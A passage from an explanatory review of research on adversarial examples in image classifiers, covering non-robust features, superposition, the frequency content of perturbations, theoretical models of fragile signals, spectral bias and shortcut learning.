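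The random-target network scored 21.4% to 23.4% on four test sets robustified with filters of increasing robustness. The fixed-target network, which rules out leakage of robust features, scored 11.1% to 14.3%. Springer and colleagues treat the fixed-target scores as a lower bound because visible shapes push that network towards the wrong answer.

The scores are only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing. The argument also holds only if the robustified pictures contain no useful non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues later found that such pictures do contain them, which weakens the argument because Type C features could then also produce a score above chance. The same networks did better on nine groups of ImageNet animals, scoring 21.8% to 24.4% for fixed targets, which Springer and colleagues compare with a chance level of 11.1%. That level is for equally large groups, but the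 nine groups of Restricted ImageNet differ in size.

Their results on transfer are stronger. They attacked networks they had trained to resist only very small perturbations, with an $\ell_2$ limit of about 1/16, and tested the resulting perturbations on ordinary networks of other designs. These networks gave the attacker's chosen label far more often than when the perturbations came from a standard network. This fits the idea that slightly robust features are the ones networks share most. It also fits the later finding that adversarial training removes bugs at small sizes, which would make an attack rely mostly on shared features.

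### Features that share the same units

Other researchers look for the cause in how a network stores its features. A layer with 512 units can represent far more than 512 features if each feature is a direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, works because few features are present in any one picture, so the overlaps rarely matter.

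An attacker can exploit small overlaps between features by changing many features at once. Suppose that 100 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and that a perturbation increases each of them by 0.1. Each adds only 0.01 to the reading for "cat", but together they add 1, as much as a fully present cat feature. No natural picture would contain that combination, and the perturbation need not look like a cat or like any single pattern that predicts one.

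In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that very small networks were more vulnerable to adversarial examples when they had more superposition, but hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), training small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and controlling the amount of superposition by varying how rarely each feature appeared. More superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

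Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in an 18-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. An iterative attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory that superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack, but activations that vary less would also be easier to reconstruct. They acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

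Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, described the mechanism more precisely. In their artificial task, each class has its own inputs and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest total, so the correct label after any perturbation is known exactly. When the network had as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial example. With fewer units, attacks succeeded and closely matched the perturbations the team had calculated from the overlaps between classes.

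Transfer depended on the training data. When the inputs were independent of each other, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. A perturbation could thus transfer because two networks arrange their features the same way, even if it contains no predictive pattern, which would undermine the use of transfer as a test for features. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because in the correlated data, activity in one class's inputs is also predictive of neighbouring classes.

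Stevinson and colleagues forced the ten CIFAR-10 classes through a layer of two units in vision transformers. They then compared each attack's effect on the eight classes not involved in it with the effect predicted from how the classes overlapped in that layer. The correlation was 0.89, and it fell to 0.16 with ten units. The narrow layer also cut ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%, so the strongest agreement comes from a much less accurate network. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability to attacks, and state that it is not necessary.

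Superposition can be compatible with the feature explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and so less overlap. In its experiments, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones, and the dropped features overlapped more with the others on average. On this account, whether a feature is fragile depends partly on how faint its pattern is in the picture and partly on what else the network stores.

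## Which frequencies adversarial perturbations occupy

Many researchers assumed that non-robust features are high-frequency features. Evidence from CIFAR-10 partly fits this assumption, but results on larger images and more direct tests contradict it. The assumption arose because people rarely notice small adversarial perturbations, and fine grain is harder to see than broad areas of tone. If it were correct, attacks should mostly change high frequencies, and a network that relies on low frequencies should resist them.

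### The Fourier heat map

Yin and colleagues measured a network's sensitivity to each frequency separately, with a method they call the Fourier heat map:

1. Take one wave $U_{i,j}$, scaled so that its squared pixel values sum to 1.
2. Multiply it by a fixed strength $v$ and by a random sign $r$ (+1 or −1), and add it to each colour channel of a test picture $X$.
3. Record the network's error rate over many test pictures.
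4. Repeat for every wave and plot the error rates on the frequency grid.

In symbols, the altered picture is

$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

The CIFAR-10 heat map uses a perturbation strength of 4, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread over 32 by 32 pixels, this changes a typical pixel value by about 32 levels out of 255, four times the usual adversarial limit of 8. The heat map therefore shows how robust a network is to strong, simple patterns not designed to fool it.

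Yin and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network made many errors when they added noise anywhere except at the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on pictures with random noise added both greatly reduced the errors at higher frequencies, but made the network slightly worse at the lowest ones. When the noise contained only the nine lowest-frequency components, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

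A noise-trained ImageNet network showed the same pattern, although the ImageNet map covers only the central 63 by 63 frequency components, which reach 31 cycles per image out of a possible 112. Some single waves also worked as crude attacks, cutting ImageNet accuracy below 10% at a strength of 24 while the objects stayed recognisable.

### The cost at low frequencies

The heat maps suggest that these training methods should improve accuracy on high-frequency corruptions and reduce it on low-frequency ones. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies. Random noise affects all frequencies evenly, so it is strong at high frequencies compared with a photograph. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over the severities.

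| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Training with added noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 |

Yin and colleagues also report that adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast corruption from 85.66% to 55.29%. This is hard to reconcile with the averages, which fall by about five points. Accuracy should be lowest at the highest severity, yet 85.66% is above the ordinary network's average of 82.3%. The larger loss appears in their description of earlier experiments by Ford and colleagues, so it may come from different networks. Accuracy on contrast fell in both comparisons, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

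The trade-off isn't inevitable. Even without its brightness and contrast changes, AutoAugment raised accuracy on all but one corruption and averaged 86%.

Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", which they made by matching the typical strength of the fog corruption at every frequency. The training lowered accuracy on foggy pictures at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe, although it made the network more resistant to single low-frequency waves. Under the frequency account, in which frequency content determines what a network learns to resist, this training should have helped against fog.

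Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which hold most of a photograph's content. Training on fog noise may also fail to help with real fog because the noise positions each wave at random, while the waves in real fog line up to form smooth haze. The network would then never have seen anything resembling fog.

### What the spectrum of a perturbation shows

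Yin and colleagues also ran projected gradient descent on every test image and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. Those that fooled the ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies, while those that fooled the adversarially trained network were mostly low-frequency, like the content of photographs.

A perturbation with its energy spread evenly across frequencies is high-frequency only by comparison with photographs. On CIFAR-10, such a perturbation has about 95% of its energy outside a disc of radius 4 around the zero frequency, while photographs have most of their energy inside it.

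The spectrum also depends on the attack. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the attack keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) note in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that this moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies. For example, if the gradient along a row of eight pixels is a single slow wave (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92, −0.92, −0.38, 0.38, 0.92), its signs are +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, −1, +1, +1, and about 15% of the energy in the row of signs is in a wave three times as fast.

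Other attacks produce mostly low-frequency perturbations. The method in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes an image's compressed code, which part of an image generator then decodes into a picture, instead of changing the pixels directly. Its perturbations concentrate near zero frequency, while those of the pixel-based attacks it was compared with extend to higher frequencies.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, split images into frequency bands and computed the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed versions of each band. They concluded that perturbations mostly occupy the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. However, a perturbation of a given size lowers this similarity more in bands where the image has little energy. The measure therefore shows where a perturbation is large relative to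 the image, which may not be where the perturbation has the most energy.

Removing high frequencies is a poor defence, even when perturbations contain a lot of high-frequency energy. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) low-pass filtered adversarial images made for several convolutional CIFAR-10 networks. As the filter let through more of the spectrum, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. For vision transformers, the decline started at lower frequencies. Chen and colleagues recommend filtering as a simple way to make networks less vulnerable, but 40% is low for CIFAR-10, and their attacks did not take the filter into account. Yin and colleagues do not expect JPEG compression to protect a network either, because an attacker who searches the low frequencies should easily find errors there.

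### The vulnerable band depends on the data

Maiya and colleagues restricted attacks to one of 64 frequencies at a time. High-frequency attacks succeeded more often on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, while low-frequency attacks succeeded more often on adversarially trained ones. This reversal did not appear on ImageNet or Tiny-ImageNet, where ordinary networks were already most sensitive to low and middle frequencies and adversarial training made them more robust across the spectrum. They found similar patterns with another architecture and with downsized ImageNet images, so they attribute the difference to the datasets.

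They also dispute a claim they attribute to Yin and colleagues, that training on low-frequency perturbations gives no protection at those frequencies. Their own networks did resist low-frequency attacks after such training. But Yin and colleagues had also found that the training protected against single waves at those frequencies, and reported failure only on fog.

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, give the best evidence that the data cause the differences in which frequencies adversarial perturbations occupy. They measured the margin in each frequency band, meaning the smallest $\ell_2$ change within that band that alters the network's prediction. On ImageNet and MNIST, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were nearly uniform.

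The team then swapped the low and high frequencies in every picture and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins largely moved to the high frequencies, though the new pattern did not exactly mirror the old one. If the architecture or training method had determined which frequencies were vulnerable, the small margins would have stayed at the same frequencies. In another test, the team trained a CIFAR-10 network for a few more passes on low-pass filtered pictures, and it became insensitive to high frequencies.

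Image size can't be the whole explanation. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) filtered the perturbations before adding them to clean images. The high-frequency part did more damage than an equally wide low-frequency part on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and images of the same size.

Measurements from 2026 also show no fixed band. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary ImageNet vision transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained one. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested attacks on models that answer questions about pictures, using 400 samples and a limit of 8 levels. Low-frequency attacks succeeded 79% of the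 time and high-frequency attacks 82%.

Attackers had exploited low frequencies well before these measurements. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) describes an attack that needs only a model's outputs. Restricting the search to low frequencies halved the number of queries needed to force a particular wrong label. The same approach changed the top result of Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service.

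Sharma and colleagues tested whether such attacks benefit from low frequencies in particular or just from having fewer components to search. They compared low, middle, high and random sets of frequency components, all the same size, and the low set always did best. Against adversarially trained ImageNet networks, perturbations limited to the low set also often beat unrestricted ones, especially when the attacker had few steps.

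Low-frequency attacks did not have this advantage against ordinary ImageNet networks. This is consistent with the heat maps, since adversarial training leaves networks comparatively vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. The advantage also disappeared on CIFAR-10, which Sharma and colleagues attributed to the dataset's small images. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results of Maiya and colleagues, who shrank ImageNet images and still found the ImageNet pattern.

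### Networks that rely on low frequencies

Adversarially trained networks often have smoother filters in their first layer. A filter is a small grid of weights that a convolutional network slides across the picture, multiplying each weight by the value beneath it and adding the results. The equal weights (1, 1) give zero on the stripes −2, +2, −2, +2, while the uneven weights (1, −1) give −4 and +4. A smooth filter, in which neighboring weights are similar, therefore responds weakly to high frequencies.

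Haohan Wang and colleagues tested whether smoothing the filters would make a network robust. They added to each first-layer weight a constant $\rho$ times the sum of its eight neighbours, without retraining. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with $\rho = 1$ for the smoothed networks. The two attack limits allow each pixel value to change by about 8 and 23 levels.

| Network | Clean | Projected gradient descent, limit 0.03 | Projected gradient descent, limit 0.09 |
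|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary, smoothed | 63.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7 | 40.3 | 3.8 |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 63.8 | 33.7 | 13.1 |

Smoothing lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on clean pictures by 22 points, and under both attacks its accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing. It also made the adversarially trained network less accurate at the perturbation limit used in its training. Part of the drop on clean pictures may come from the enlarged weights rather than the smoothness, because the method doesn't rescale them and the later layers never adapted to them. Wang and colleagues conclude that robust networks tend to have smooth filters but that smooth filters don't always make a network robust.

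Huang and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet only on low-pass filtered CIFAR-10 pictures. It classified 92.03% of ordinary test pictures correctly but only 0.05% under a 20-step attack with a limit of 8 levels. An adversarially trained network scored 81.98% on ordinary pictures and 51.69% under the attack. Both networks relied mainly on low frequencies, but the first had almost no robustness, so the low-frequency content of photographs evidently contains non-robust features too.

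Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the perturbations used during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 were always concentrated at low frequencies, but the network's margins grew most at high frequencies. They reproduced a similar effect in artificial data with two useful features. Slightly increasing the gap between the classes along one feature made the network switch abruptly to that feature and ignore the other. The frequencies of the training perturbations therefore don't show which features a network will stop using.

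In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), Shao, Ren and colleagues studied networks trained both to classify pictures and to match recordings of human brain activity. Some of these networks resist attacks better than ordinary ones. Across seven brain-matched networks and four controls, robustness rose with the share of perturbation energy between 28 and 56 cycles per image (rank correlation 0.98) and with the share below 3.5 cycles (0.87). It fell with the share between 56 and 112 cycles (−0.81).

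Shao and colleagues then tried to produce the same robustness by changing the training images. In 30% or 50% of them, they scrambled the positions of all waves outside a chosen frequency band, so that only the band kept usable structure. Favouring the band from 28 to 56 cycles made networks less robust, even though that band had correlated most strongly with robustness. Favouring low frequencies helped slightly at best, though it shifted the perturbation spectra much further than brain matching had. Favouring both bands made networks less robust than ordinary training did. Shao and colleagues infer that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of whatever makes the brain-matched networks robust.

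## Theories of why training picks up weak and invisible signals

No single frequency band accounts for the fragile signals that networks learn, so theorists have studied simplified data and networks, where they can calculate which signals training will pick up.

### Many weak pixels

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe data in which the most accurate rule is also fragile. Each picture belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong pixel equals the class in, say, 95% of pictures. Every other pixel is noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted very slightly towards the class.

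A weak pixel shifted by 0.03 toward the correct class predicts that class only 51.2% of the time. Averaging 10,000 such pixels keeps the shift at 0.03 but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average is right 99.87% of the time. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.06 against the class, the shift becomes −0.03 and the average is right only 0.13% of the time, while the strong pixel barely changes.

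Ordinary training favours the average of the weak pixels because it is right more often than the strong pixel. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on these data, any classifier with high accuracy on ordinary pictures must have low accuracy under this attack. When the strong pixel is right 95% of the time, a classifier that gets a fraction $\delta$ of ordinary pictures wrong gets at most a fraction $19\delta$ right under attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary pictures is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack. More training data cannot remove this limit, because it applies to every classifier.

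In the model, the noise in different pixels is independent. If the noise in every pair of pixels instead has a correlation of 0.01, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.1 and is right only 62% of the time. But if the shifts alternate in sign from pixel to pixel, adding and subtracting pixels in the same pattern cancels the shared noise and restores the 99.87% accuracy. Neighbouring pixels in photographs vary together, so weak evidence adds up best in patterns along which photographs vary little, and many of those patterns are fine-grained.

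Real networks lose more accuracy to adversarial training when the permitted attack is larger. In tests by Tsipras and colleagues, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 92.2% without adversarial training to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with attack limits of 2, 4 and 8 levels. With few training pictures, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller perturbations tended to be enough to fool the more accurate ones. On one of its fitted curves, the change per pixel needed to fool a model shrinks to about a third as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The models differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the comparison cannot identify the cause.

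When a linear classifier was trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens, ordinary training put weight even on pixels very weakly linked to the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel whose link fell below a threshold. Deep networks do not treat single pixels as separate features, so this result supports the mechanism only in a setting much like the theoretical model.

### Learning from perturbations alone

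Under the same model, a classifier can learn from adversarial perturbations on wrongly labelled pictures, as networks did on the fixed-target set. If an attacker moves every weak pixel by 0.06 towards the opposite class, leaves the strong pixel alone, and relabels the picture with that class, a picture of class +1 ends up with weak pixels shifted by −0.03 and the label −1. The weak pixels then predict the new labels exactly as well as they predicted the true labels on ordinary pictures, while the strong pixel is wrong 95% of the time.

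The best rule for this relabelled set relies mostly on the weak pixels and gets 99.4% of ordinary pictures right, even though it associates the strong pixel with the wrong class. With a smaller attack of 0.02, the weak pixels still lean towards the original class, so a classifier trained on the result misclassifies almost all ordinary pictures, as in Goh's example with swapped labels.

The calculation doesn't use a trained network, so this kind of learning does not require copying an earlier model. But the calculation assumes two classes and an attacker who knows exactly how the data are built. A real network reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, far below 99.4%, which suggests that the signals in photographs are much messier.

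### The geometry of the data and of the attack

Ilyas and colleagues extended the model to data whose pixels can vary together. Their two classes follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with opposite means, $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, which records how much the data vary in each direction. The best classifier is

$$y = \mathrm{sign}\left(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\right)$$

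If the directions vary independently, the weight on each is the difference between the classes along it divided by its variance. A pattern that hardly varies between pictures can thus get a large weight even when the classes differ only slightly along it. Under an attacker's $\ell_2$ limit, changes of the same size count equally in every direction. A change that is small in $\ell_2$ distance can therefore be very large compared with how much the data normally vary in that direction, and the classifier responds to it strongly. In this model, vulnerability is the mismatch between $\ell_2$ distance and distance measured relative to the data's normal variation.

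Theorem 1 gives the extra loss that an attack causes and shows that, for a fixed total variance, this loss is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions. For example, suppose two directions have a total variance of 2 and the constant that penalises large perturbations is 4. The extra loss is 1.56 when each direction has a variance of 1, and 6.52 when the variances are 1.6 and 0.4. In the second case, the direction with variance 0.4 accounts for 6.11 of the extra loss.

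Theorem 2 describes what adversarial training learns. The means stay the same, but the classifier behaves as if the data varied more than they do:

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

The term $1/\lambda$ grows from zero with the size of the permitted attack. When $1/\lambda$ is 0.1, a true variance of 0.01 is learned as 0.137, and a true variance of 1 is learned as 1.19. The weight on the low-variance direction shrinks about fourteenfold, while the weight on the high-variance direction shrinks by about a sixth. Adversarial training thus makes the model rely less on fragile patterns, including those that help on ordinary pictures.

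The theorems assume Gaussian classes, an $\ell_2$ attack and, for Theorem 2, a sufficiently small limit on the attack's size. Goh's linear test on trucks and frogs fits them, since the high-frequency patterns, which vary little, were the least robust. Deep networks fit less well. Huang and colleagues trained a network only on low-pass pictures, which lack the finest, lowest-variance patterns, and it still had almost no robustness. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) points out that in some Gaussian models, ordinary training alone should produce a robust linear classifier, unlike what happens in real networks. It instead analyses a two-layer network on more structured data, and proves that ordinary training leads to a fragile solution there and adversarial training to a robust one.

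Ilyas and colleagues also point out that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. They describe similar data on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still finds a fragile one.

### Spectral bias

The models so far describe which signals a trained classifier ends up using, but not which it learns first. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) found that networks learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. In one experiment, a six-layer network was trained to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with 5 to 50 cycles between 0 and 1, from 200 sample points. It fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. Small random changes to the trained weights also damaged the network's fit to the fast waves more than its fit to the slow ones.

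"Frequency" here means how fast the network's output changes as its input changes, which is different from spatial frequency in the image. Two rules show how far the meanings can diverge:

- A rule that adds the odd pixels of a row and subtracts the even ones responds most to the finest stripes an image can hold. As a function it is linear, so its output changes at a constant rate.
- A rule that switches between two answers ten times as a flat grey picture brightens from black to white uses only the lowest spatial frequency, but its output changes rapidly.

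Spectral bias therefore doesn't imply that networks ignore fine image detail. The fragile average in the many-weak-pixels model is linear, and networks should learn linear functions early. Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) also separate the two meanings of "frequency" in *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, though they hold that networks learn low frequencies before high ones in both senses.

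The theory behind spectral bias covers networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Rahaman and colleagues prove that the strength of such a network's function at frequency $k$ falls at least as fast as $1/k^2$ in every direction, and much faster in most. High frequencies need large weights, and training increases weights gradually, so they argue that networks learn high frequencies late. The argument is plausible, but it relies on an upper bound and does not prove the learning order. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that very wide networks learn simpler functions faster when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, but photographs are not spread that way.

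Experiments on images support the existence of spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues added a wave-like error to the labels of two classes of handwritten digits. A slowly varying error harmed the network's performance on new digits, but a rapidly varying one hardly affected its best result, because the network learned the true labels before it began to fit the error. In *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021), Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs found the bias in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Training changes that improved CIFAR-10 accuracy tended to produce functions that varied faster overall but more slowly near the examples of each class. The researchers also report that the bias is sensitive to the low spatial frequencies that dominate photographs, so the frequency of the learned function and the spatial frequency of the image are linked in practice, although they are different.

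### Which image frequencies come first

Haohan Wang and colleagues tested the order in which networks learn spatial frequencies. They trained one 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and another with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise. The second needed 300 passes through the data to reach a training accuracy comparable to the first's after 100. Throughout training, they measured how well each network classified copies of its training images with the high frequencies removed.

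After a single pass, the network with true labels correctly classified about 40% of the copies filtered at a radius of 4. The network with shuffled labels never learned much from those copies. Wang and colleagues conclude that a network with true labels learns low frequencies first and high ones later, while a network that has to memorise treats both alike.

Their evidence for the second half of this claim is weaker, because a network that has memorised exact pictures may fail on any heavily altered copy, whatever frequencies it relies on.

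One conjecture is that networks learn broad content first because people labelled the pictures by what they could see, so relying on that content reduces the loss fastest early in training. If so, networks should learn high-frequency content first when the data has a distinctive high-frequency signal. This fits the finding that networks first learned whichever artificial class had the most distinctive spectrum.

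### A bias from small filters

A network's architecture may also push it towards fine patterns. Convolutional networks mostly use small filters, which cannot respond to only a narrow range of frequencies, whereas a filter as wide as the image can match a single frequency exactly. For example, a filter with three equal weights in a row responds to a pattern that alternates with every pixel a third as strongly as it responds to a constant.

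Earlier work showed that full-width linear convolutions favour solutions that use few frequencies. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) build on this in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*. They prove that, in linear networks, narrowing the filters moves more of the learned pattern's energy to high frequencies.

To test how this affects learning, they hid a faint class-specific pattern in the low, middle or high frequencies of every CIFAR-10 training and test image. They made the high-frequency pattern a thousand times weaker than the low-frequency one, to match the lower energy of photographs at high frequencies. The table gives the test accuracy (%) of linear networks with three hidden layers. Comparable linear networks scored 35% to 41% without a hidden pattern.

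| Network | Low band | Middle band | High band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small filters, same weights at every position | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Small filters, separate weights at each position | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Filters as wide as the picture | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Every unit connected to every pixel | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |

All four networks found the low-frequency pattern, but only the one with small, shared filters made full use of the other patterns, so small filters are not enough without shared weights. This network's advantage was much smaller with a single hidden layer, where it scored 53.6% on the high band.

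The theorem covers only linear networks, but nonlinear convolutional networks also exploited patterns scattered across the spectrum much better than fully connected ones. The data also affect which frequencies a network is vulnerable to. Attacks on the different architectures had similar spectra on MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency content, and the frequency-swapping test by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues shows that networks are vulnerable largely at the frequencies that carry information. The high-frequency bias affects only which frequencies a network is vulnerable to, since the standard attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of test pictures for every architecture, including those without the bias.

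### Availability against predictivity

A network may rely on a signal that is easy to extract instead of one that is more often right. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call ease of extraction "availability" and how often a signal is right "predictivity". They generated data with a core feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so no more often. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it in the input.

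When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the stronger one. If it was strong enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias toward the stronger feature was larger in deeper networks and very small in linear models.

A theorem for two-layer networks explains the direction of the bias. Let $a$ be a feature's strength and $\mu$ its class difference, which rises with its predictivity. Given two features, a linear network is equally sensitive to both whatever their strengths, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to the one with the larger product $a\mu$. By the paper's conversion, $\mu$ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The ReLU network should therefore be more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is more than about 1.24 times as strong as the other.

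That number is a rough guide at best. The proof assumes extremely wide networks, an approximate formula for the ReLU units, and classes so tightly clustered that either feature would nearly always predict the class correctly. It also gives only the direction of the bias, not its size, because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the measure that Hermann and colleagues use. In the experiments on depth, the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature, far beyond the predicted crossover.

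Tests on images are consistent with the general idea. An 18-layer ResNet classified pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class. It relied more on the larger shape even when that shape's colour was less predictive. On photographs of birds against land or water, the network relied on the background more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved the network's recognition of the birds.

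Hermann and colleagues did not test invisible signals, but their theory predicts that a network should underuse a faint pattern when a strong, visible feature is nearly as predictive. That would help explain why networks rely on the lowest frequencies even where finer texture is more predictive. But a faint pattern that covers the whole picture may be easier to extract than a bold one that covers a few pixels, so amplitude alone doesn't determine how available a pattern is.

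### How reliable a cue is early in training

Availability and predictivity can both change during training if the data change. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* that a network's reliance on a shortcut depends on how well the cue predicts the label early in training. They laid one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 picture and varied how often the texture matched the picture's class. At a match rate of 10%, which is chance, the texture does not help the network predict the class.

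They trained a small convolutional network and an 18-layer ResNet this way, then continued training on pictures whose textures strongly predicted the label. To see which cue the networks used, they tested them on pictures in which object and texture indicated different classes. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each cue, averaged over both networks.

| Early match rate | Object, before further training | Texture, before further training | Object, after one pass | Texture, after one pass |
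|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.5 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 82.7 |
| 25 | 24.3 | 29.0 | 1.7 | 94.1 |
| 50 | 15.4 | 55.8 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| 75 | 8.8 | 74.7 | 0.2 | 99.4 |

An unreliable early cue reduced the networks' reliance on texture, but one pass through the new data removed most of the benefit. After 48 passes, every network followed the texture every time. Even in the best early result, the networks recognised the object in fewer than a third of the conflicting pictures.

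The protection lasted longer on handwritten digits drawn with textured strokes. After one pass of further training, a small convolutional network still recognised the digit in 63.3% of conflicting pictures if the early match rate had been 25%, compared with 12.5% if it had been 75%.

Degrading the training pictures did not stop CIFAR-10 networks from relying on the texture when it still predicted the class perfectly. These networks followed the texture in 98.1% of conflicting pictures even before further training.

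The results support the hypothesis for strong, visible cues that the team planted in the images. Park and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 test as a controlled benchmark, not as evidence about natural shortcuts in the dataset. Faint natural signals may also behave differently, because a network can take longer to find them and researchers can't set their match rate without first identifying them.

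## How architecture, pretraining and training data change reliance on high frequencies

Researchers often compare trained models to find out which designs depend on fine detail. Two models from a public collection usually differ in architecture, training set and training recipe, so a gap between them rarely has a single cause. Researchers also measure reliance in different ways. Some remove a band of frequencies from the test images, some add noise to a band, and some examine the spectrum of a network's internal activations. A model can look dependent on high frequencies by one measure but not by another.

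### Attention averages, convolution takes differences

A vision transformer turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers called a token. In a self-attention layer, each output is a weighted average over all the tokens:

$$z_j = \sum_i a_{ji}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ji} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i a_{ji} = 1$$

Here $v_i$ is the content of token $i$, and the weight $a_{ji}$ depends on how well tokens $i$ and $j$ match. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) describes this as a trainable smoothing operation.

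Suppose four tokens hold the values 10, 14, 10, 14. Averaging them with equal weights gives 12 everywhere, which removes the alternation. Any weighted average lies between 10 and 14, so averaging can shrink the alternation but cannot enlarge it. A convolution can enlarge it because its weights can be negative, and the filter (1, −1) from the earlier example doubles it.

Attention only tends to smooth its input. Its weights depend on the content, so neighbouring tokens can attend to different positions, and a smooth row of 0, 1, 2, 3 could come out as 0, 3, 0, 3. A convolution with equal weights also smooths.

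Park and Kim compared the strength of the highest and lowest frequencies in each layer's activations in trained ImageNet networks. In the transformer, attention layers almost always reduced high frequencies, except early in the network, where they increased them. The layers between the attention layers, which process each token separately, increased high frequencies. The ResNet also amplified them.

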